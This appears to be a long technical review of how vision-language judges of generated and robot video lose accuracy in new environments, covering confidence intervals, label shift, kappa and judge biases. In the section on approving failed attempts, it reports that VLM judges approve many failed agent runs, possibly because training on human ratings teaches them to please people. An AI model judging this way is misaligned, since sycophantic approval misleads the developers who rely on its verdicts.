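The IPV-Bench test also involved new generators. The clips used for optimisation came from Hailuo, Kling, Mochi and Tongyi, and the test clips came from other families such as Sora and Luma. The new program had an F1 of 0.520 on the combined set of impossible and real clips. Measuring any drop due to the new generators would require a comparable score on new clips from the four original families.

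*WorldLens* (2025) describes WorldLens-Agent, a version of Qwen3-VL 8B tuned with LoRA on human feedback. It scores generated driving videos on qualities such as realism, physical plausibility and safe behaviour, and explains each score. The paper gives examples of its scores and explanations for videos unlike those in the training data. These examples can show that the explanations still make sense, but measuring accuracy would require human scores for both familiar and unfamiliar driving videos, ideally with one generator left out of the tuning data.

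### Which changes cost the most?

Balanced accuracy and F1 use different scales, so the table below gives each loss as a share of the original score. For balanced accuracy, only the part above 50% counts.

| What was new | Familiar | New | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects in view (Flamingo) | 89.7% | 88.8% | 2% |
| Video generator (program optimised on 50 clips) | 0.234 | 0.213 | 9% |
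| Camera angle (Flamingo) | 89.7% | 83.8% | 15% |
| Task (Flamingo) | 85.0% | 59.3% | 73% |

Judges' performance drops by far the most on new tasks. This makes sense, because a new camera angle only changes how success looks, so the judge can still apply the definition of success it learned. UNIVERSE's results are consistent with this, since its questions stayed the same on every map and its average accuracy barely changed.

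The 73% figure probably overstates the problem for current judges, because it comes from a 2023 study of an early VLM. RoboReward 8B was also tested on new task descriptions, and still had lower error than its untuned version on most datasets. It did worse on the towel and table-setting datasets, so the risk remains.

How well a judge holds up may depend more on how much the video quality changes than on which model produced the video. The loss on the new generator, LTX-2, was small, but LTX-2 belongs to roughly the same generation as Seedance and Veo 3. VideoScore fell to chance when it moved from older generators to newer ones. UNIVERSE's large losses on the smaller WHAM's rollouts also suggest that the change in quality matters.

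A change in the mix of good and bad clips can reduce a judge's reliability as much as a new task can. A test set of only flawed videos would have hidden the Spotlight program's false alarms on real footage.

The comparison still doesn't show how much worse a judge does on a kind of robot it wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues could measure this with the data they have by removing one of their 14 kinds of robot from the training set, tuning the 4B judge again, and comparing the two versions on that robot's recordings. Repeating this for each kind of robot would take 14 training runs of a fairly small model.

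## How should an accuracy gap between environments be read?

A judge can score lower in a new environment for several reasons, and only some of them are flaws in the judge. For example, on yes-or-no questions about actions, UNIVERSE answered 29 of 30 correctly on map A (Skygarden) and 20 of 30 on map G by strict accuracy, a gap of 30 percentage points. That gap could come from chance, harder clips, a different mix of outcomes, mistakes by the human raters, or faults in the generated video. Each explanation needs a different test, and the test for chance requires only the numbers that Hendriksen and colleagues published.

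### Could it be chance?

The 30 clips from each map are a sample, and another 30 would give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy. The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × SE, where

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of clips, and SE is the standard error. For map A this gives a range of 90% to 103%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that textbook intervals are also too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a single score, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

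[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Map | Correct | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 of 30 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% |
| G | 20 of 30 | 50% to 84% | 49% to 81% |

Fisher's exact test compares the two maps directly. Across the 60 clips, UNIVERSE gave 11 answers that were not fully correct, one on A and ten on G. If the map made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.006. Bowyer and colleagues note that this test is conservative, so the evidence may be slightly stronger. The size of the gap is much less certain. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval for the difference of 11 to 48 points.

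The calculation so far ignores that map G was singled out for having the lowest score of six unseen maps. A low score is more likely to occur by luck among six maps than on one chosen in advance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the probability by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.03 for six maps. But binary action questions also stood out among six combinations of task and format. Correcting for all 36 comparisons gives 0.20, which is weak evidence.

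A chi-squared test checks whether all seven maps could share the same accuracy, so no map has to be singled out. The maps had 29, 29, 29, 28, 23, 21 and 20 correct answers. If accuracy were the same on every map, the probability of differences at least this large would be about 0.0002. Multiplying by six to correct for the choice of task and format raises this to about 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation for the differences between maps.

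It is less clear that UNIVERSE did better on Skygarden because its tuning clips came from there. It answered 29 of 30 questions correctly on Skygarden and 150 of 180 on the six unseen maps together, a difference with a p-value of 0.09. Maps B and C had the same score as Skygarden, and D had one fewer correct answer, although all three, like G, were absent from the tuning data. If being new were enough to lower accuracy, it should have dropped on B, C and D too. Either E, F and G differ more from Skygarden than the other maps do, or something else about their clips made the questions harder.

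Looking for causes after the fact creates the same multiple-comparisons problem. *Ego2Act* (2026), a benchmark of generated first-person video, reports that its judge's errors grew with the length of the reference video (correlation 0.46). The p-value was 0.02 before correcting for the other features the researchers examined and 0.09 after. Video length is worth testing again, but this result alone doesn't establish it as a cause.

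### How small a gap can 30 clips reveal?

Hendriksen and colleagues justify their sample size by assuming that scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 30 clips, that gives a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.2/√30, or about 7 points. But when each score is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. At 67% accuracy, this is 0.47, and the margin is about 17 points. A standard deviation of 0.2 would be correct only if accuracy were about 96% (or 4%). Reaching a margin of 7 points on map G would take about 167 clips.

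The assumption makes more sense for a clip's average over all six questions. If each question had a standard deviation of 0.47 and the six answers were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.19. That margin could apply to the overall score for a map, but it would be far too small for a single question format.

Small samples also make it easy to miss a real loss of accuracy. Suppose a judge is 90% accurate in its tuning environment. With 30 clips from each environment, a standard test would detect a drop four times out of five only if the judge's true accuracy in the new environment were about 60% or lower. Detecting a drop to 80% equally reliably would take about 200 clips per environment.

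The similar action averages on Skygarden and the unseen maps are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Strict accuracy differs by only 0.2 points, but the margin of error is about 10 points even if every answer is treated as independent, so a true fall of several points could easily go undetected.

### Six questions about one clip

The answers are unlikely to be independent, because the same clip supplies all six questions. If an explosion hides the character's feet, the judge may get all three action questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. They add a term for how similar the scores within each group are:

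SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s is an answer's score, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers i and j about the same clip. When every clip has m questions and scores within a clip have a correlation of ρ, the formula is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

On map G, 57 of the 90 action answers (63%) were fully correct. The margin of error is 10 points if the answers are independent, but it would be 14 if the three answers about each clip had a correlation of 0.5. Larger groups can widen the margin more. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

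Clustering within clips doesn't affect the comparison of 29 with 20 correct answers, since each clip supplies only one binary action question. Clustering within rollouts could matter if several of the 30 clips came from the same rollout and so showed the same character and scenery. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula gives overly narrow intervals when there are few groups. They recommend a Bayesian model that lets accuracy vary from group to group.

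For a claim about new maps in general, the relevant sample is the six maps. UNIVERSE's strict accuracy on binary action questions averages 83% across them, and an interval based on the variation between maps runs from 69% to 98%. Adding clips from the same maps would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of the variation comes from differences between the maps. A more precise estimate for new maps would require testing more maps.

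*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for these calculations, including clustered standard errors, paired comparisons and corrections for multiple tests. The library's input is the score for each item, which is a good reason to publish individual answers as well as averages.

### What the average can hide

UNIVERSE's action average stayed steady because gains in the other formats offset a fall on binary questions. A change in the mix of actions can hide a loss even more completely. In this invented example, a judge recognises each action less accurately on a new map, but its overall accuracy rises.

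| Action | Share of old-map clips | Accuracy, old map | Share of new-map clips | Accuracy, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoverboard | 20% | 95% | 60% | 85% |
| Evasion | 40% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Jump | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| All clips | | 67% | | 73% |

The judge lost 10 points on each action, but the new map has far more of the easy hoverboard clips. To correct for this, the researcher can weight the new map's accuracy on each action by that action's share of clips on the old map. This gives 57%, which is 10 points below the old map's accuracy. Doing the same for UNIVERSE would require its score for each action on each map.

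*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts across ten datasets, shows that average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on a subgroup. On a dataset of online comments, a standard model was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on the worst-scoring subgroup.

Some losses in accuracy appear only when two changes happen together. In the benchmark's satellite images, accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the images also came from a different period. The UNIVERSE study can't be used to test for such a combined effect because its lower-quality rollouts all show Skygarden, and nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on lower-quality rollouts of an unfamiliar map.

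### Is the new environment simply harder?

A judge can score lower on a new map because the map is difficult for any judge. *WILDS* gives the example of software trained to find wheat heads in photographs from Europe and tested on photographs from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to separate, and even a model trained on North American photographs would make more mistakes.

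The solution, as with the retrained text judges, is to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. In the same A(train, test) notation, the raw gap splits into two parts:

A(old, old) − A(old, new) = [A(old, old) − A(mixed, new)] + [A(mixed, new) − A(old, new)]

The first bracket estimates how much harder the new environment is. The second estimates how much accuracy the judge loses because it hasn't trained there. "Mixed" means that data from the new environment replaces some of the old training data, so the amount of training stays the same.

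On the North American test set of wheat photographs, the model with mixed training scored 63.3% and the ordinary one scored 49.6%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, not counting any difference in difficulty between the environments. This estimate may be slightly low because the mixed model has to learn both environments at once.

The same experiment would be practical for UNIVERSE. WHAM-1.6B was trained on gameplay from all seven maps, so recordings of map G exist, and the game's logs can supply the labels. Suppose a judge tuned on footage from both Skygarden and G answered 90% of the binary action questions on G correctly. About 23 points of the 30-point gap would then come from the lack of training on G, and 7 from its difficulty. If the new judge still scored 67%, tuning on more maps would not close the gap.

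Testing both judges on the same clips also makes the comparison more precise, because a hard clip affects both scores. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference as

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

where A and B are the two judges and ρ is the correlation between their scores. If the two standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference by about 30%. Maps A and G can't be paired in this way because they have different clips.

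Training on the difficult cases doesn't always reduce an accuracy gap. *WILDS* used New York police records to test a model that predicted whether a pedestrian stopped by police was carrying a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and places, and training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences. The paper suggests that the records for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

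When retraining isn't possible, comparing many models can help. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, which tests whether image classifiers keep their accuracy on new pictures. They built a second test set for ImageNet, a standard image collection, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and they considered three causes:

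- an adaptivity gap, in which researchers had chosen models that happened to suit the old test images
- a distribution gap, in which the new images differed in some systematic way
- sampling error, meaning an unlucky draw of new images

With 10,000 new images, sampling error could explain only about one point of the accuracy drop. An adaptivity gap was also unlikely. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they followed years of repeated testing. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

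Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could almost exactly recover the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images, so small choices about which images to include had moved accuracy by more than 10 points. Hendriksen and colleagues also removed unsuitable clips before their study, and differences in what remained on each map could easily produce gaps of that size.

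A developer could apply this method by testing UNIVERSE on maps A and G alongside several judges that nobody tuned on either map. If the untuned judges also scored lower on G, that would suggest that G is harder. If they lost 10 points and UNIVERSE lost 30, most of UNIVERSE's loss would need another explanation. The comparison judges would have to be reasonably good at the task, because a judge that is already guessing on A can't get much worse on G.

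A clip can also be hard to judge because the judge doesn't receive the frame that shows the deciding event. *CodingVBench* (2026), a test of video evaluators, describes a VLM judge that rejected a verified sword-fighting video because it detected no contact between the blades. The contact may have happened between the sampled frames. The judge also rejected a copy with altered colours, and a reader without the result for the original might have blamed the colour change for that rejection.

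UNIVERSE receives eight frames from each 14-frame clip, whereas the raters watched the whole clip. Asking people to answer from the same eight frames would show how many errors come from missing evidence. If they couldn't tell a jump up from a level jump either, adding frames would be a better remedy than more tuning.

### What if the people are wrong?

Human ratings contain errors, and those errors usually make a good judge look worse. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the reference labels are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the judge. The judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

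measured accuracy = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The judge appears to be 86% accurate. If only 2% of the labels in the old environment were wrong, it would score 93% there, and a 7-point gap would appear even though the judge hadn't changed.

Rater error could explain only a small part of the gap between A and G. By the earlier estimate, the raters disagreed on about 3% of answers on A and 14% on G. If each rater errs independently at a rate of e, two raters disagree on 2e(1 − e) of yes-or-no decisions, so e is about 1.5% on A and 7.6% on G. Scored against labels with those error rates, a judge whose true accuracy is 95% in both environments would appear 94% accurate on A and 88% on G, a gap of about 5 points. The adjudicator's rulings should reduce this gap further.

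The calculation fails if the raters and the judge make the same mistakes. That may have happened here, because the raters could see UNIVERSE's answers. High agreement between the two raters doesn't rule this out, since seeing the same answer could have influenced both.

A better test is to have several people label the clips without seeing the judge's answers, then recalculate the gap using only the clips they all agree on. If the gap remains, human error is unlikely to be the cause. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because clips that people agree on are probably also easier for the judge.

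### When only the outcomes change

Label shift can lower accuracy even if a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as in the earlier example of 100 recordings. It also changes kappa, as the table shows for two invented judges. The lenient judge has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity. The even-handed judge has 90% for both.

| True success rate | Lenient judge, accuracy | Lenient judge, kappa | Even-handed judge, accuracy | Even-handed judge, kappa |
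|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 0.44 | 90% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 88% | 0.59 | 90% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 78% | 0.55 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.35 | 90% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 62% | 0.12 | 90% | 0.43 |

The lenient judge's accuracy falls from 88% to 67% when the success rate drops from 80% to 20%, because it was always poor at spotting failures and the new environment has more of them. A developer might wrongly conclude that the judge can't handle the new environment.

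Kappa is even less stable. The even-handed judge is right 90% of the time in every row, but its kappa ranges from 0.43 to 0.80. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly all attempts succeed, so the same accuracy then produces a lower kappa. A kappa measured on a balanced test set therefore isn't comparable with one measured on a robot that almost always succeeds.

Some researchers replace kappa with Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) reports that kappa fell sharply toward zero on groups of documents with very uneven labels, while AC1 did not. But AC1 still depends on the success rate. For the even-handed judge, it rises from 0.80 when 50% of rollouts succeed to 0.88 when 95% do.

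Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers should use that measure to choose judges. In the table, it is 77.5% for the lenient judge and 90% for the even-handed one in every row. They also show why this measure suits comparisons between models. If two robot policies differ in true success rate by Δx, the judge will on average measure a difference of

Δy = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × Δx

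The lenient judge's multiplier is 0.55, so a 20-point difference between two policies shrinks to 11 points. For example, policies that truly succeed 40% and 60% of the time would appear to succeed 62% and 73% of the time. A later section explains how to correct such scores.

Calculating sensitivity and specificity separately in each environment tests for a change in the mix of successes and failures. If both stay the same, the accuracy gap comes from the mix rather than the judge. If specificity falls, the judge is missing a larger share of failures, perhaps because failures in the new environment are subtler. The binary scores for UNIVERSE can't be split this way because the balance of "yes" and "no" answers is missing.

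UNIVERSE's two raters rated a similar share of answers fully correct on both maps, so a change in the mix of ratings can't explain why their kappa was so much lower on G than on A.

### Did the judge fail, or the world model?

Developers often test a world model by comparing the action they commanded with the action that software recognises in the generated video. *Matrix-Game* (2025), which describes a world model for games, does this with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action from the frames. If the command was "left" and the network infers "right", either the world model moved the character the wrong way or the network misclassified the action.

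Suppose a world model carries out 90 of 100 commands, and a judge correctly names the visible action in 80% of clips. Suppose also that whenever the judge misreads a failed rollout, it names the commanded action. The results are then as follows.

| What the clip shows | What the judge answers | Clips | Matches the command? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded action | Commanded action | 72 | Yes | Nowhere |
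| Commanded action | Another action | 18 | No | Judge |
| Another action | The action shown | 8 | No | World model |
| Another action | Commanded action | 2 | Yes | Both |

The match rate is 74%, and the judge causes 18 of the 26 mismatches. On a harder map, the world model might carry out only 70 commands, and the match rate would fall to 62% with no change in the judge's accuracy. Hendriksen and colleagues avoided much of this confusion because their raters compared UNIVERSE's answers with the frames. Poor rollouts can still lower a judge's accuracy, though, as they did with WHAM-140M.

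Testing the same judge on real video is a good first step. *OnlyAct* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a network that picks the commanded action from three options. It tested the network on real frames from DMLab (a 3D game environment), Minecraft and Habitat (a simulator of indoor spaces), and on frames from a world model adapted to each environment. The last column is estimated from these results, assuming that the network is equally accurate on real and generated frames and that its mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong options.

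| Environment | Correct on real frames | Matches on generated frames | Estimated share of commands carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMLab | 99.7% | 90.1% | 90% |
| Minecraft | 90.0% | 82.1% | 91% |
| Habitat | 78.7% | 76.7% | 97% |

By match rate alone, the world model follows commands worst in Habitat, but after allowing for the network's own mistakes, it follows them best there. A developer who skipped the test on real frames might have tried to fix the wrong environment.

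The assumption of equal accuracy is the weak point. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. The paper used an inverse dynamics model to infer actions from real videos, then replayed those actions on a real robot with 90% accuracy. It concludes that failures on generated video must come from the video. But a network that works on real footage can still misread generated footage, as UNIVERSE seems to have done with multiple-choice questions, so people still need to label some generated clips to check the network's accuracy on them.

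*Beyond Prompt Imitation* (Ding, Cao et al., 2026) applies the check to individual questions. A small video generator tries to reproduce a reference clip, and a VLM judge first answers a checklist about the reference. Any question the judge gets wrong there doesn't count toward the generator's score, so the generator doesn't lose points for things the judge can't recognise. But the remaining questions are the easier ones, so the final score may be higher than it would be on the full checklist.

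Another approach is to measure the action and its result separately, as *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) does for generated videos of a cube puzzle. One program infers from the motion which face turned, and another reads the sticker colours afterward. If the turn is right but the colours are wrong, the world model has generated the movement without updating the puzzle correctly. Unreadable stickers count as errors, unlike the unclear answers in the UNIVERSE study.

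A match can be misleading too. *Action Forcing* (2026), a paper on a method for training world models, points out that a generated video may match its command just by continuing the earlier motion. If a character is already running left, the video will still match the command "left" even if the controller input has no effect on the world model. Changing the command to "right" reveals the problem, because the character should then turn around.

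Replacing the judge with a conventional measuring tool doesn't always help. *WorldMark* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models, notes that tools for estimating camera movement assume a rigid scene. A failing world model may distort the scenery, making the tool unreliable just when the developer needs it. The benchmark also measures a world model's response time. If a character responds to a "left" command half a second late, a short clip may show only the previous action, and a judge that accurately reports that action will seem wrong.

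### Causes, signs and tests

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Wide intervals, or a gap found only by picking the worst environment | Use Wilson intervals, correct for the number of comparisons, and allow for clips with several questions |
| Mix of questions or actions | A steady average, with separate scores moving in opposite directions | Score each format and action separately, then apply the same mix to both environments |
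| Harder environment | Judges with no tuning in either environment also score lower | Tune a judge on footage from both environments and test it on the same new clips |
| Missing frames | The judge overlooks brief events | Ask people to answer from only the frames that the judge receives |
| Human error | Raters disagree more in the new environment | Collect labels without showing the judge's answers, and recalculate on clips with full agreement |
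| Mix of outcomes | Accuracy or kappa changes, but sensitivity and specificity don't | Calculate sensitivity and specificity in each environment |
| World model's fault | The clip doesn't show the commanded action | Have people label the visible action, and test the judge on real footage too |
| Judge's loss from the shift | The gap remains after the other checks | Check whether a judge tuned on footage from both environments beats the original on the same clips |

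## Which biases do judges inherit from pretraining and tuning data?

If nothing else explains an accuracy gap, the judge itself is less accurate in the new environment. One reason may be that its answers depend on expectations from training as well as on the video. Pretraining on text and images from the internet teaches a VLM what usually happens, and tuning teaches it which answers are usually right. These expectations help in a familiar environment but can be wrong in a new one, where the judge may give the expected answer even though the frames show something else.

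### Approving failed attempts

Agreement bias, a judge's tendency to approve behaviour that people would fail, is the most direct threat to success detection. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with about 1,300 recordings of AI agents using a web browser or desktop computer. The judge received the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, and labelled each attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as a pass. The correct answers came from scripts that can read the hidden state of the website or computer, after the researchers had fixed errors in the web scripts.

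The table shows six of the 14 model configurations in the main comparison. The paper reports covering more than 13 model families, though these 14 configurations come from only four developers. The "two steps" columns show the remedy described below.

| Judge | Sensitivity, usual prompt | Specificity, usual prompt | Sensitivity, two steps | Specificity, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
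| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 89% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

With the usual prompt, every judge recognised successes better than failures. The weakest approved about two-thirds of the failed attempts.

Sampling more verdicts didn't make the judge better at recognizing failed attempts. Andrade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each web recording eight times and took the most frequent verdict, but its specificity stayed at about 48%. A single verdict was right 91% of the time on successful attempts and only 48% of the time on failed ones, and a majority vote can't correct a judge that is wrong about half the time on failed attempts. Removing the "partial success" label cut specificity on the web tasks from 47% to 36%, apparently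 because the judge called some attempts full successes that it would otherwise have called partial ones.

Andrade and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers train VLMs partly on human ratings, which can teach a model to please people even when that makes it less accurate. A model may also fail to use what it knows when a question is asked in an unhelpful way. The study doesn't test the first explanation, but it gives some support to the second, because the same models judge better after they write down what success requires.

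The remedy has two steps:

Step 1: (task, first screenshot) → description of what success should look like

Step 2: (task, full recording, that description) → verdict

Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest phone case of a certain kind, and the agent searches for phone cases and buys the first result. With the usual prompt, a judge may accept this and write a justification for it. If the judge has already written that the agent should compare prices, it can reject the attempt for not doing so. When the judge instead wrote its criteria and verdict in a single step, it tended to fit the criteria to the recording, and performance fell.

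GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, gaining 25 percentage points in specificity and 14 in accuracy, from 60% to 74%. GPT-5 gained 9 points in specificity and 5 in accuracy. The model's own criteria also worked better than the benchmark's human-written rubrics. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a specificity of 71% with its own criteria and 53% with the human ones.

All six judges in the table also rejected slightly more true successes. Some of these additional rejections may come from the scripts, which pass an agent that buys the first result without comparing prices if that result happens to be the cheapest. Rejecting such a run for lack of evidence of a price comparison is arguably correct.

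### Why agreement bias gets worse elsewhere

A lenient judge approves more failures in environments where agents fail more often. The desktop agent in this study succeeded on 22% of its tasks. In 100 attempts, a judge with the measured 97% sensitivity and 63% specificity would approve about 21 successes and 29 failures, so most of its approvals would be failures. With the two-step method, it would approve about 20 successes and 15 failures, but a developer who trained a robot or agent on the approved recordings would still be using many bad examples.

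Andrade and colleagues also found more agreement bias when the judge was weaker or the agent stronger. A capable agent's failures probably look more like successes. This is compatible with the earlier experiment in the ManiSkill3 simulator, where judges did better on an improved robot policy than on the starting one. That experiment measured whether successes scored above failures, and a judge can rank attempts well but still approve too many if the pass mark is too low.

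The two-step method also helped when the judge's verdicts guided an agent during its tasks. The web agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with a two-step judge. For the desktop agent, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%.

There is less evidence from robots. In one simulated task, an arm had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a wrench on it. Every 20 time steps, the judge compared the first and latest frames and could make the robot replan its movements. The arm succeeded in 12 of 50 rollouts (24%) without a judge, 8 of 50 (16%) with the ordinary judge and 16 of 50 (32%) with the two-step judge. With so few rollouts, the two-step judge's improvement over no judge could easily be due to chance.

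A judge tuned to answer with short labels, as UNIVERSE was, might not be able to write useful criteria. Another VLM could write them, since Andrade and colleagues found that weaker models can write useful criteria for stronger models and for models from other families.

### Generous scores for generated video

Video judges can be too generous as well. In *Benchmarking Scientific Understanding and Reasoning for Video Generation using VideoScience-Bench*, Hu, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2025) prompted seven video generators to show scientific experiments, such as a balloon containing some water held near a candle flame. The balloon shouldn't burst at once, because the water absorbs heat. Experts rated the videos from 1 to 4 on five measures, and VLM judges, given a description of what should happen, rated them on the same scale.

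The table gives the average difference between the judges' scores and the experts' after Hu and colleagues rescaled the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A positive number means the judge scored higher than the experts.

| What the judge scored | GPT-4o | GPT-5 pro | GPT-5 pro, with checklist and vision tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set-up follows the prompt | +0.22 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| The expected result occurs | +0.13 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
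| Other motion obeys physical laws | +0.37 | +0.32 | +0.29 |
| Objects don't change without cause | +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| Frames follow each other smoothly | +0.38 | +0.28 | +0.21 |

GPT-4o was too generous on all five measures. GPT-5 pro was stricter than the experts about the set-up and the result, but still too generous about motion, unexplained changes and smoothness. Those three depend most on comparing frames closely, so GPT-5 pro may be less lenient in general but miss some visual faults.

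The exact sizes of these gaps are doubtful. On the fourth measure, the experts' rescaled scores average about 0.61 across the seven generators. Adding GPT-4o's gap of 0.42 gives slightly more than the scale's maximum of 1, so Hu and colleagues may have rescaled the two sets of ratings differently. The paper also refers to a high false-positive rate, but the gaps are differences in average scores, which don't show how many bad videos a judge would pass.

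The remedy again makes the judge work from written criteria. A language model turns the prompt and the expected result into a checklist, and the judge must cite particular frames as evidence for each deduction. Vision software adds measurements, such as whether an object keeps its identity between frames. With both additions, GPT-5 pro's excess fell from 0.27 to 0.18 for unexplained changes and from 0.28 to 0.21 for smoothness. The checklist alone accounted for only 0.02 to 0.03 of each reduction, so most of the improvement came with the software.

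Generosity distorted the ranking of the generators less. The rank correlation between GPT-5 pro and the experts was 0.89 with no additions and 0.96 with the checklist, though seven generators are too few for a precise estimate. A generous judge may therefore be good enough for choosing between world models but not for deciding whether one is ready for use.

Every video in the comparison came from a generator, so these results don't show whether judges prefer AI-generated video to real video. GPT-4o may be generous to all video. The benchmark includes real reference videos for 40 of its 200 prompts, so experts and judges could score the real and generated versions without knowing which were which. If judges favor generated content, their scores would exceed the experts' by more on the generated versions. This test would matter to anyone using a judge to decide whether a world model's rollouts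 are as good as real footage.

### Seeing what is usually there

Judges also miss faults because they are biased toward how objects normally look. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. They then asked five VLMs from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had.

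On the original pictures, every model answered every question correctly. On the altered ones, average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of the answers would have been correct for the normal object. Accuracy on questions about animals' legs was 2%. On yes-or-no questions about altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were correct 25% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

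The vision encoders don't seem to be the main problem. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of VLMs' vision encoders (presumably from open models, since outsiders can't inspect commercial ones), and it got the leg-counting task right 95% of the time. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the extra leg, but the language part of the model failed to use it. Changing the image resolution also made little difference.

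Tuning UNIVERSE left its language decoder unchanged, so the decoder keeps whatever biases it learned in pretraining. The tuning may still help visual details reach the decoder.

World models often make mistakes of this kind. They may generate a robot hand with an extra finger, or a character in its usual outfit but missing an arm. A judge that recognises the hand or the character may then describe the normal version instead of the generated one. This bias does more harm on a faulty rollout than on real footage, because the errors a developer most needs to find are departures from what usually happens.

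Telling the models to check their answers or rely only on the picture barely helped, nor did showing them examples of altered animals with the right count. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% at best on a subset of the questions, but accuracy was lower when the reasoning ran longer still. Access to cropping and zooming tools raised o4-mini's score only from 23% to 25%, largely because the model used them on just 30% of the questions.

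Removing the background worked much better, raising average accuracy from 17% to 38% and reducing the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. The background apparently helps the model recognise the subject, and recognising it triggers the usual answer. A developer could apply the same idea to video by cropping each frame to the robot's gripper and the object it holds.

However, cropping would be risky for action questions, because UNIVERSE needs the ledges around the character to tell a jump up from a jump down. An evaluator could crop the frame for questions about an object's shape or identity and keep it whole for questions about movement. The gain on still pictures may not carry over to either kind of question.

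### Preferring the more detailed answer

Some judges compare two written answers about an image, such as two descriptions of a scene, and choose the better one. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, removed the image and found that the judges did almost as well without it. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o chose the same answer as people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the image never added more than about four points.

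The judges relied on how informative an answer was, meaning how much explanation and detail it gave beyond a minimal reply. In one example, the judge compares two answers to a question about a park's name. One correctly states that the picture doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and falsely adds that it appears on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer, although the same model, when asked directly, correctly replies that it can't tell.

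Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. They then defined

informativeness bias = accuracy when people prefer the more informative answer − accuracy when people prefer the less informative one

GPT-4o had a bias of 59 points as a judge (85.3% − 26.3%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 41 points. Longer answers tend to contain more detail, but length explains only part of the effect. GPT-4o's bias was still 45 points when the researchers kept only pairs of similar length.

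The benchmark had largely hidden this bias because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so always choosing it would have scored slightly higher than any of the eight judges in the study. When Zou and colleagues changed the mix so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Accuracy can fall for the same reason in a new environment. If a VLM describes familiar footage accurately but gives confident, false descriptions of unfamiliar footage, a judge that prefers detail will become less accurate even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

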